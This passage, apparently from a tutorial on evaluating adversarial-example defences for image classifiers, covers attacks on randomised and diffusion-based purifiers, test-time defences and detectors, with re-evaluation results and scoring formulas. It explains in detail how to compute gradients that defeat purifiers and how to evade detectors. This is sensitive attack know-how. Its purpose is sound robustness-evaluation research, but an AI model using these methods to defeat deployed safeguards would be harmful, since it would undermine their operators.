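| | Clean | AutoAttack | Adaptive | Worst case per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 82.92% | 46.74% | Not run | At most 46.74% |
| With dummy classes | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% | At most 29.52% |

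To fill in the last column exactly, the evaluator needs to run every attack on the same images at the same budget and record which images each attack succeeded on. A large gap between the AutoAttack and adaptive columns needs an explanation, because it means that something in the defence made AutoAttack overestimate robustness.

The result of an adaptive attack applies only to the model that the evaluator attacked. RobustBench lists a best known accuracy of 7.40% for a DenseNet-121 with Xiao et al.'s defence, while Tramèr and colleagues measured 0.16% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with the same defence. Because the models differ, RobustBench gives the lower figure in a note rather than as the result.

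RobustBench also marks entries whose AutoAttack result may be unreliable. The mark appears on Xiao et al.'s model but not on the top MeanSparse entry, and a BPDA attack later lowered that entry's accuracy by two points. Evaluators should therefore run an adaptive attack even when an entry has no mark. They should describe the attack in enough detail for others to improve on it, including the loss, the number of steps and restarts, any parts of the defence it replaced, and any versions of the attack that failed.

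## Testing defences that add randomness or clean the image

RobustBench excludes classifiers that make random choices or run an optimisation loop, so evaluators have to build their own tests for these defences. Randomised defences, which may randomly resize the image or add noise, give the attacker a different gradient each time.

Cleaning an input with a generative model is called purification. The best-known purifiers use diffusion models, which may take dozens of network passes to clean one image. Computing a gradient through all of these passes can take more memory than a graphics processor has.

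Other defences run an optimisation during each prediction, often gradient descent, to adjust the image or the network. The gradient through this optimisation is slow to compute and may vanish, explode or not exist. Many purifiers are also random, so an attacker has to deal with both noise and long computations.

### Averaging over random draws

The standard remedy for noisy gradients is expectation over transformation (EOT). At each PGD step, the attacker runs the defence several times on the same image and averages the gradients. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, write this as

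∇ₓ E[L(f(φ(x)), y)] ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(φᵢ(x)), y),

where f is the classifier, L the loss, y the correct label, and φ₁ to φ_N are N random draws of the defence's transformation. This version follows the average of the losses. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, instead average the logits first and follow the loss of that average prediction:

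∇ₓ L((1/N) Σᵢ f(φᵢ(x)), y).

The two versions can favour different images. Suppose a two-class defence averages its predicted probabilities over two draws, and an attack can reach either of two images:

| | Correct class, draw 1 | Correct class, draw 2 | Average probability | Average of the losses | Loss of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.505 | 1.96 | 0.68 |
| Image B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

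The defence labels image A correctly and image B incorrectly, but the average of the losses is higher for A because the single draw at 0.02 contributes most of it. An attack on a defence that averages its predictions should therefore use the loss of the averaged prediction.

If the defence classifies a single random draw, the average of the losses is the natural choice, since it estimates the expected loss on that draw. With cross-entropy, however, this average can still lead the attack to prefer image A, which fools only one draw, over image B, which fools both. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) analyses an attack that lowers the probability of the correct class directly. With that loss, averaging the losses gives the same result as computing the loss from the averaged probabilities.

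The error in the averaged gradient shrinks with the square root of N, so halving it takes four times as many samples. As with attack steps, the practical check is to double the number of samples until robust accuracy stops falling. When Wang and colleagues attacked DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, going from 5 to 10 samples lowered average robust accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, and going from 10 to 20 lowered it by another 1.4, so it had not quite stopped falling. On a different purifier, the same two changes lowered it by 7.5 and 0.5 points, so 10 samples were nearly enough.

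The evaluator also needs to score the finished adversarial images over enough random draws. Du and colleagues ran the same attack three times on 60 images. When they purified each image once, robust accuracy was 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. When they averaged over 50 purifications, it was 55.00%, 56.67% and 58.33%.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

An attacker who fails against a random defence can submit the same image again and may succeed, whereas a defence without randomness would return the same result. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this advantage the "nag factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If the defence labels an image correctly with probability p, and the draws are independent, it does so N times in a row with probability pᴺ. An attempt that succeeds 20% of the time will therefore succeed at least once in ten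 tries with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

The formula applies to one image at a time. A defence with 80% robust accuracy on a single attempt drops to 11% after ten attempts if every image fails on 20% of draws, but stays at 80% if a fifth of the images always fail and the rest never do.

Evaluators also summarise the draws in different ways. Suppose four images fail on 0, 2, 6 and 10 out of ten draws:

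- The average accuracy over all draws is 55%.
- A majority vote over the ten draws gets two images right, or 50%.
- If one failure in ten counts as a success for the attacker, only one image survives, or 25%.
- A single draw per image gives 25%, 50% or 75%, depending on luck.

A robust accuracy for a random defence means little unless the report states how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the figure is an average over those attempts or the share of images classified correctly in all of them. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure had an average robust accuracy of 42.54%, but only 22.66% of images were classified correctly in all ten attempts. Without an attack, average accuracy was 90.98%, and 76.56% of images were classified correctly all ten times.

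Wang and colleagues also proved that an unbiased estimate of robustness requires at least as many draws per image as the attacker has attempts. With fewer draws, the usual estimate tends to be too high. A single draw makes each image look either perfectly safe or certain to fail, and using one overstated DiffPure's robustness to ten attempts by 17.9 points.

The right number of attempts depends on the application. A login system might block someone after ten failures, but a spammer can resend a message indefinitely, as Kassis and colleagues point out. They recommend that purifiers classify by majority vote, because a single purification is safe only if the chance of an error is negligible.

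Randomness can also make an attack look too strong. If a defence mislabels an image on 2% of draws with no attack, and the attack code checks the label at each of 100 steps, it will record at least one "success" 87% of the time. Du and colleagues therefore save the final images and score them with fresh draws. The paper introducing *DiffAttack*, a 2023 attack on diffusion purifiers, reported 46.88% robust accuracy for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues rescored the attack with 50 purifications per image, they got 61.57%. Scoring saved images is also faster, taking 27 seconds per image for one slow purifier, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation.

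Lucas and colleagues propose removing a defence's randomness when testing it. When they made DiffPure use the same noise for every prediction, its robust accuracy fell from 88% to 67%. Alternating between three noise patterns restored it to 88%. They conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. Later attacks brought the random version far below 67%, which weakens the comparison between the two versions. Fixing the noise is still a useful check, since a large fall in accuracy suggests that randomness was hindering the attack.

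### Gradients through a diffusion purifier

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure. It first mixes the image x with random Gaussian noise ε:

x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε,

where α depends on the chosen noise level t\*. With a common noise schedule and the t\* = 0.1 that they used on CIFAR-10, the two weights are about 0.95 and 0.32. A diffusion model, which has learned to turn noise into realistic images, then removes the noise in many small steps. The noise should drown out the attacker's change while leaving enough of the image to recover its content. More noise steadily lowers clean accuracy, while robust accuracy first rises and then falls.

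The attacker needs a gradient through all the denoising steps. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, so its memory use grows with their number. Evaluators have used four ways around this:

- **BPDA** treats the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works for blurring and JPEG compression, which stay close to the original image, but not for diffusion models, which change even clean images substantially.
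- **The adjoint method** obtains the gradient by solving a second equation along the denoising path. It needs little memory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.
- **A surrogate** removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and uses the gradient of that shorter process.
- **Checkpointing** stores only the image between steps and recomputes each step when the gradient calculation reaches it. The result is exact, and in Du and colleagues' test it took about twice as long as ordinary backpropagation.

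The choice matters a great deal. Against DiffPure, Du and colleagues measured 86.08% robust accuracy with BPDA and 42.75% with exact gradients.

### The re-evaluations of DiffPure

Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack with EOT and adjoint gradients and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 5.4 points above the best comparable adversarially trained model. The table shows how the estimate changed, with all attacks at the same budget.

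| Evaluation | Gradient | Attack steps and samples | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Adjoint | AutoAttack, 20 samples | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Surrogate | 200 steps, 20 samples | One purification | 46.84% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | Approximated from one purification | 150 steps, 10 samples | Average of ten | 42.54% |
| Same | Same | Same | Any failure in ten | 22.66% |
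| Kassis and colleagues, 2024 | Exact | 100 steps, 10 samples | Majority of ten | 39.45% |
| Same | Same | Same | Any failure in ten | 17.19% |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Exact | 100 steps, 20 samples | Average prediction over 50 | 42.75% |

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that measured robust accuracy depended on both the attack and how its gradients were computed. Under PGD, robust accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. Under AutoAttack with surrogate gradients, it was 63.60%. They recommend PGD with EOT for these defences, using exact gradients if memory allows. *ADBM* (2024) used this attack with exact gradients, computed with checkpointing, and measured 45.83%. Neither more steps nor more samples lowered the figure further.

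A method that gives exact gradients in theory can give wrong ones if the code has errors. Kassis and colleagues found faults in every earlier checkpointing implementation they examined. In some, rounding probably made the denoising network run at slightly different time steps during recomputation than in the original pass. With corrected code and only ten attack steps, they reduced DiffPure's accuracy on a single purification to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier evaluation that used supposedly exact gradients.

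Estimates based on one purification, an average or a vote now agree fairly well, at about 39% to 48%, which is close to the 44.04% of Madry et al.'s 2018 model. However, the evaluators used different classifiers and only 256 to 512 images, which gives a sampling error of two to three points. The much lower figures come from evaluations that count an image as a failure if the defence fails in any one of several attempts. Kassis and colleagues' 17.19% may reflect more than ten attempts, because their attack checked ten purifications at every step and stopped at the first failure.

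Researchers still disagree about EOT itself. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging fails when fooling the defence requires different changes to the image on different draws. If half the draws require raising a pixel's value and half require lowering it, the gradients cancel, even though an attack on one half alone would succeed half the time. Their attack gives more weight to draws that share a weakness, and it lowered DiffPure's average accuracy to 42.54%, compared with 52.73% under PGD with EOT.

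Kassis and colleagues repeated the comparison with their corrected gradients and a majority vote, and the selective attack lost most of its advantage. DiffPure kept 38.28% accuracy under the selective attack and 39.45% under the ordinary one, a difference of three images. On GDMP, a purifier that uses the original image to guide the denoising, the selective attack was weaker, leaving 25.39% accuracy compared with 16.8% for the ordinary attack. Gradients can cancel in principle, but inaccurate gradients seem to have been the larger problem here.

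### Other purifiers

GDMP's robust accuracy fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under Lee and Kim's surrogate attack. In MimicDiffusion's case, a missing gradient path hid nearly all of the defence's weakness. MimicDiffusion generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software leaves out by default. The original paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Once Kassis and colleagues included the missing path, robust accuracy was 25.78% with a majority vote over 128 purifications, and 2.73% when a single misclassified purification counted as a failure.

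Du and colleagues also attacked a purifier that takes 1,500 small random steps towards images that a separate network scores as realistic. Their retrained version of it had 49.8% robust accuracy under BPDA and 6.08% under an attack using exact gradients. On ImageNet at 4/255, they lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from a reported 40.93% to 22% with one classifier and from 44.39% to 34% with another, though they tested only 100 images.

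Some new purifiers are still evaluated with weaker tests. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports an average of 66.23% across three norms and uses BPDA attacks to compare its purifier with others. *NADD* (2026) uses the adjoint method where exact gradients need too much computation. Neither result is necessarily wrong, but DiffPure lost more than 20 points when evaluators replaced the same kinds of gradient.

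Nie and colleagues presented purification as protection against unforeseen attacks, because the purifier never trains on a particular attack. Kassis and colleagues tested this with smooth changes that affect many neighbouring pixels together, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a norm. DiffPure kept at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with majority voting. This weakens the claim that purification protects against unforeseen attacks, although it does not refute a claim about robustness within a norm bound of 8/255.

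### Defences that optimise at test time

*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, by Croce, Gowal and colleagues, found nine such defences less robust than reported. It also compared each one with its static model, the same classifier without the adaptation. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except Chen et al.'s, which are at 2/255.

| Defence | What it does during prediction | Earlier result | New result | Static model | Inference time |
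|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang et al. | Passes features through a differential equation | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Chen et al. | Corrects the network's internal activations | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Wu et al. | Raises the loss summed over all classes | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Alfarra et al. | Raises confidence in the predicted class | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Shi et al. | Makes predictions agree across altered copies | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
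| Qian et al. | Makes the image look clean to a second network | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| Hwang et al. | Does the same using internal activations | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Mao et al. | Restores structure expected in natural images | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Yoon et al. | Adds noise and removes it with a generative model | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

None of the five defences built on an already robust model improved it, and four made it slightly worse. Yoon et al.'s defence added 33.7 points to an undefended classifier, and Lee and Kim later measured a similar 33.48%. But ordinary adversarial training does better without the defence's 176-fold increase in inference time.

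Alfarra et al.'s defence moves each image so that the classifier becomes more confident in the label it has already chosen. This almost never changes the label, so the defence had little chance of working. The extra confidence flattens the loss, which stops attacks that rely on scores, but accuracy under an attack that used only the predicted labels was 66.6% with or without the defence.

Several of the original evaluations made adversarial images on the static model and then tried them on the full defence. This is a sensible check, but AutoAttack by default returns the unaltered image when it fails, so most of the images transferred from an already robust model were clean. Kang et al.'s defence scored 60.9% on images from AutoAttack but 52.2% on the highest-loss images from APGD.

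They recommend starting with such transfer attacks and black-box attacks, then attacking the full defence with APGD. If its gradients fail, the evaluator should try several BPDA approximations. Against Shi et al.'s defence, for example, a 1,000-step attack that averaged the gradients at all the intermediate images of the clean-up loop reduced accuracy to 3.7%.

Diffusion purifiers are slow for the same reason these loops are. Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use, and voting over ten purifications makes it about ten times slower. Faster samplers reduce the delay. In *ADBM*'s tests, cutting one sampler from 100 denoising steps to ten lowered DiffPure's clean accuracy from 93.50% to 92.18% and left its robust accuracy at about 41%.

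Croce, Gowal and colleagues still consider test-time adaptation promising. It has improved accuracy on naturally corrupted images, such as blurred ones, and an adaptive defence can respond to each input in ways that a fixed network cannot. They also suggest that the defender's extra computation could become an advantage if it forced the attacker to use even more. This would help only if it made successful attacks infeasible, and the attacks in the DiffPure re-evaluations still succeeded after days of computing.

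## Scoring defences that may reject an image

A defence with a detector can reject an image instead of labelling it. An attack on such a defence succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the altered image and the detector accepts it.

Robust accuracy needs a matching definition. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts a defence as robust on a test image if it accepts the unaltered image with the correct label and if, for every allowed change, it either rejects the result or labels it correctly. If D(x) is the defence's output, either a class or "reject", then

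robust accuracy with rejection = (1/N) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[D(xᵢ) = yᵢ and D(xᵢ + δ) ∈ {yᵢ, reject}].

Rejecting a clean image therefore counts as an error, while rejecting an altered one does not. Four images show the effect:

| | Unaltered image | Worst altered image | Attack | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accepted, right label | Rejected | Fails | Yes |
| 2 | Accepted, right label | Accepted, wrong label | Succeeds | No |
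| 3 | Rejected | Rejected | Fails | No |
| 4 | Accepted, right label | Accepted, right label | Fails | Yes |

The defence stops three attacks out of four, but its robust accuracy with rejection is 50% because it never gives a usable answer on image 3.

A defence that rejects every image detects 100% of attacks and has an attack success rate of zero, yet it is useless, and its robust accuracy with rejection is zero. *ATRO* (2020), which presents a method for training classifiers that may abstain, penalises each rejection and notes that if the penalty is zero, the model can reject all its data. *GAT* (2019) uses two scores. A clean image counts as correct only if the defence accepts it and labels it correctly, while any altered image that the defence rejects counts as properly handled. Rejecting everything would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, so the second score is meaningless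 on its own.

Tramèr's definition is generous in letting a defence reject an image after any change, even one brightness step in one pixel, which ordinary camera noise could cause. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) instead lets the penalty for a rejection depend on the size of the change. It also proposes a curve of robust accuracy from which an evaluator can calculate the total loss under different penalties.

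### Detection rates and false alarms

Most detectors compute a score for each image and reject images that score above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked images that the detector rejects, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots one rate against the other for every threshold. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

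The AUC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use because they reject a large share of clean images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second network, the verifier, to check a classifier's labels. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the verifier's AUC under an adaptive ℓ2 attack was 71.5%. But at a false-positive rate of 1% it caught only 1.6% of the attacks, and at 5% it caught 2.4%, about half as many as rejecting 5% of images at random would have caught.

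Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, preferably with the full ROC curve. Overall accuracy can't replace this, because an accuracy of 60% could come from a detector that catches a fair share of attacks with no false alarms or from one that rejects many clean images.

The F1 score, which combines the true-positive rate with precision (the share of alarms that are real), has a similar weakness. If half the test images are attacked, a detector that flags every image has a precision of 50% and a true-positive rate of 100%, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 66.7%. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) reports an average F1 of 90.1% for its best detector under standard attacks and 70.0% under an adaptive one. The second figure is barely above the 66.7% that flagging every image would give on an evenly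 split test set, and many of the individual scores under adaptive attack lie between 66.4% and 66.8%. Mizrahi and colleagues also chose the threshold separately for each attack to maximise F1, which a defender who doesn't know the attack in advance cannot do.

Another problem with precision is that it depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks, has a false-positive rate of 1%, and receives a million images, of which one in 10,000 is an attack. It catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also rejects 9,999 of the 999,900 clean images. Only 95 of the 10,094 rejected images are attacks, so its precision is 0.94%.

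| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 0.99% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 99.97% | 0.027% | 100 | 270 | 27% |

When attacks are rare, a tenfold cut in false alarms improves precision far more than perfect detection does. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), also found that the false-alarm rate was the limiting factor for systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. Test sets often hide this problem because they contain a high proportion of attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) sets its threshold for a 2% false-positive rate, but reports precision on a test set in which half the images are attacks. At that false-positive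 rate, a detector that caught 95% of attacks would have a precision of 98% on such a set, but under 0.5% if one image in 10,000 were an attack.

The last row of the table uses the rates that Wan and Yang measured in *VoteAlign* (2026) for a detector protecting CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They set the detector's threshold on 50,000 clean ImageNet images and tested it on 100,000 others, of which it rejected 27. Measuring such low rates requires samples of this size. A detector that rejects none of 1,000 clean images could still have a false-positive rate as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.1% amounts to ten images.

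The 99.97% detection rate is much weaker evidence, because all of Wan and Yang's attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector. Grosse et al.'s detector also did well on that kind of test.

### The 2017 study of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner's paper, the founding study of how to evaluate detectors, tested ten detectors from seven papers and defeated them all. Six were much less effective than believed even against a strong attack that ignored the detector. Against attackers who knew about the detector, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two were effective only on simple datasets. The detector that was hardest to defeat measured the model's uncertainty.

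Their general method merges the classifier and the detector into one function with an extra class for "adversarial", so that an existing attack can treat the whole defence as an ordinary classifier. If Z_F(x) holds the classifier's N logits, and the detector's output Z_D(x) is positive when it rejects the image, the merged function G is

G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the N real classes,

G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for the extra class.

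Suppose an altered cat image has logits of 5 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "truck". If the detector outputs 0.4, the extra class scores 1.4 × 5 = 7 and wins, so the merged function rejects the image. If the detector outputs −0.4, the extra class scores 3 and "dog" wins. An attack that makes "dog" the top class of G has therefore fooled both parts. (The formula assumes that the largest logit is positive. Adding the same constant to every logit can ensure this without changing any label.)

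Carlini and Wagner chose this form because it is mostly linear. Their attack uses a single constant to balance the loss against the size of the change, and no constant works well if the loss varies by several orders of magnitude during the search.

The table shows four of the detectors. The last column gives the average ℓ2 change that an informed attacker needed, with the figure for the undefended network in brackets.

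| Detector | What it examines | Strong attack that ignores the detector | Informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong et al. (MNIST) | The image, with a second network | 98% detected | 2.31 (2.05) |
| Metzen et al. (CIFAR-10) | Internal layers, with a second network | 81% detected, 28% false positives | 0.227 (0.169) |
| Feinman et al. (MNIST) | Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Detected | 3.81 (2.05) |
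| Li and Li (CIFAR-10) | Statistics of internal layers | 56% detected, 40% false positives in the first stage | Not needed |

Metzen et al.'s detector caught 99% of simple attacks such as FGSM, and its weakness appeared only against stronger attacks. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector needed changes 34% larger than before, but they were still invisible. Li and Li's detector accepts an image only if every stage accepts it, which raised its total false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 98%.

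Feinman et al.'s detector needed a different attack from the one used on the merged function. Carlini and Wagner first made an ordinary adversarial example, then started a second search from it with an added penalty for being detected. The penalty dropped to zero once the image looked more typical than half of the training images, so the search didn't try to make it more typical than that. On MNIST, the changes needed to evade detection were large enough for people to begin to notice them. The detector didn't work on CIFAR-10 in the first place.

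### Attacking the classifier and detector together

The more common approach is to add the two losses, but the sum can be high even when one condition fails, as with Hu et al.'s four-term attack. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this perturbation waste, because the attack uses part of its budget on a condition it has already met.

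Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, works on one condition at a time. At each step, the attack follows the classifier's gradient alone if the classifier doesn't give the target label, and the detector's gradient alone if it does.

This can go back and forth without progress when the two gradients conflict. Orthogonal gradient descent therefore removes from each step the part that affects the other condition. If a is the direction that best fools the classifier and b the direction that best evades the detector, a classifier step follows

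u = a − (a·b / b·b) b,

which is at right angles to b. Take a = (2, 1) and b = (−1, 1). Since a·b = −1, a step along a would make detection more likely. Here b·b = 2, so u = (2, 1) + 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5), and u·b = 0. A small step along u leaves the detector's score almost unchanged and still makes progress against the classifier, because u·a = 4.5. A detector step swaps the roles of a and b. If the two directions are exactly opposite, nothing remains of u and the attack has no direction to follow.

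Bryniarski and colleagues tested both attacks on four detectors published at leading conferences. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing just any wrong label. The table gives success rates at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, with the detectors set to a 5% false-positive rate for the new attacks.

| Detector | Dataset | Originally reported | Selective | Orthogonal |
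|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot: plants patterns in training that lure attacks | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis: inspects internal activations | CIFAR-10 | At most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency: compares two classifiers | CIFAR-10 | At most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis: looks for unusual patterns in neighbouring pixels | ImageNet | 3% | Not run | 98.8% |

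At the more common budget of 0.031, the better attack succeeded every time against all four detectors. Even when the detectors rejected half the clean images, it succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time. The steganalysis result is slightly less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector and replaced its final stage with a small neural network.

Neither the orthogonal nor the selective attack is always better. Against dense layer analysis, the orthogonal attack succeeded less than half as often as the selective one, so an evaluator should run both and count a success by either. Bryniarski and colleagues also warn against applying their method blindly to new defences.

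Direct attacks are just as effective against standard detectors. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four of them, including one that rejects images when the classifier's confidence is low, and 97% to 100% of the successful adversarial examples got past each one. Their own verifier did better, letting through 57% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. It let through 96% under an ℓ2 attack, but that attack had a budget of 3.0, six times the usual one.

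The 57% is less impressive once converted into robust accuracy. The classifier labelled about 93% of clean images correctly, and the attack reached its target label at least 96.4% of the time. The attack therefore defeated the whole defence on at least 55% of the correctly labelled images, so robust accuracy with rejection is at most about 42%. Madry et al.'s adversarially trained model has 44.04% at the same budget without rejecting anything. The verifier's training was a form of adversarial training, since it learned to recover the true label from attacked images. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed that part, 99.8% of attacks got through.

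### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr proved that detecting attacked images is not much easier than labelling them correctly, at least if computing time is ignored. Any detector that is robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier that is equally robust at distance ε/2. Researchers often turned to detection because it seemed easier.

Given a possibly altered image x̂, the classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the label of x̂. If not, it searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that image. If there is none, it guesses.

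To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at distance ε on a clean image x with label y, and let x̂ be any image within ε/2 of x.

- If the detector accepts x̂, it must label it y, because x̂ is within ε of x.
- If it rejects x̂, the search cannot come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
- Whatever accepted image x′ the search finds, its distance from x is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The detector accepts x′, so it must label it y.

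The classifier therefore returns y in every case. Its robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least the detector's robust accuracy with rejection at ε, and its clean accuracy is no lower than the detector's. The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The classifier is slow because it must search for an accepted image near x̂. This is a hard optimisation problem when the detector is a neural network, so the classifier is impractical.

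Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of another image that the classifier labels differently. This includes clean images near a boundary between classes, so the detector's clean accuracy may be as low as the classifier's robust accuracy.

### Checking published claims

The theorem gives evaluators a quick plausibility check. They convert the claim about the detector into robust accuracy with rejection at ε, then compare it with the best known classifier at ε/2. If a paper reports only error rates, Tramèr uses the bound

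robust accuracy with rejection ≥ 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate − clean error,

where the false-negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses. For example, Raghuram et al. reported a clean error of 5% on CIFAR-10, with 19% of attacks missed at a false-positive rate of 20%. This amounts to a robust accuracy of at least 56% at an ℓ2 budget of 4. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had 10% at a budget of 2. An AUC alone is not enough for this calculation.

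Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. These are some of the comparisons:

| Detector | Dataset | Budget | Claimed, with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma et al. | MNIST | ℓ2, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Miller et al. | CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Lee et al. | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
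| Xu et al. | ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Roth et al. | CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |
| Jha et al. | ImageNet | ℓ∞, 2/255 | At least 30% | 55% |

None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. Most had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks, and later attacks broke many of these detectors. The classifier figures date from 2022 or earlier, so a new claim needs to be compared with current results. The best known CIFAR-10 classifier now has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, so a detector claiming more than this at 16/255 would imply a new record for robust classification.

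Passing the check is no evidence that a claim is true. Roth et al.'s detector passed the check but caught none of the attacks that Tramèr and colleagues designed for it.

Failing the check doesn't prove a claim false either. The detector might be a breakthrough, or slow classifiers might be easier to make robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts the second explanation because robustness seems to be limited by data rather than computation. Adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the difficulty is achieving the same on new images. This argument is reasonable, but it rests on experience with current methods and is not part of the proof.

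The theorem also allows a detector to be as robust at 8/255 as the best classifier is at 4/255, which would be a substantial gain for an application that can tolerate rejected images. Certified defences, whose robust accuracy is proved, come close to this limit. A certified detector by Sheikholeslami et al. has 37% robust accuracy with rejection at 8/255, and a certified classifier by Zhang et al. has 39% at 4/255.

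Finally, the proof works only for distance measures that obey the triangle inequality, as the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms do. It doesn't cover attacks that place a patch on the image if the threat model measures them by the size of the patch. Two patches of size ε/2 in different places can make a change that no single patch of size ε could make, so the step from ε/2 + ε/2 to ε fails.

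## Testing detectors that rely on the model's uncertainty

Many detectors score images by the classifier's uncertainty. Researchers had two reasons to expect adversarial images to look uncertain. First, an attack moves an image away from the natural photographs in the training data, and networks whose predictions match on those photographs may differ elsewhere. Second, an attack that makes the smallest possible change stops just past the boundary between two classes, where their probabilities are nearly equal. But an attacker allowed a larger change can go further past the boundary.

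### Entropy and its two parts

The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. It is zero bits when one class has probability 1, and 3.32 bits when ten classes are equally likely. If several networks, or several random passes through one network, each give a prediction p for the same image, the entropy splits into two parts. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, write the split as

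H(E[p]) = E[H(p)] + I,

where E is the average over the passes. The left side is the total uncertainty. The expected entropy E[H(p)] is the average uncertainty within each pass, and researchers usually attribute it to ambiguity in the data. The mutual information I measures how much the passes disagree, and they usually attribute it to the limits of the model. Two images with two possible classes show the difference (uncertainties in bits):

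| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes disagree | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Passes agree | (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The second image gets these scores whether its label is right or wrong.

Neither part can be negative, so an attacker who pushes the total towards zero also pushes both parts towards zero. If the average probability of one wrong class reaches 0.99 in a ten-class problem, the total is at most 0.11 bits.

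There are several ways to produce the passes. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units of a network on each pass. A Bayesian neural network draws its weights from a probability distribution on each pass. An ensemble uses a different, separately trained network for each pass.

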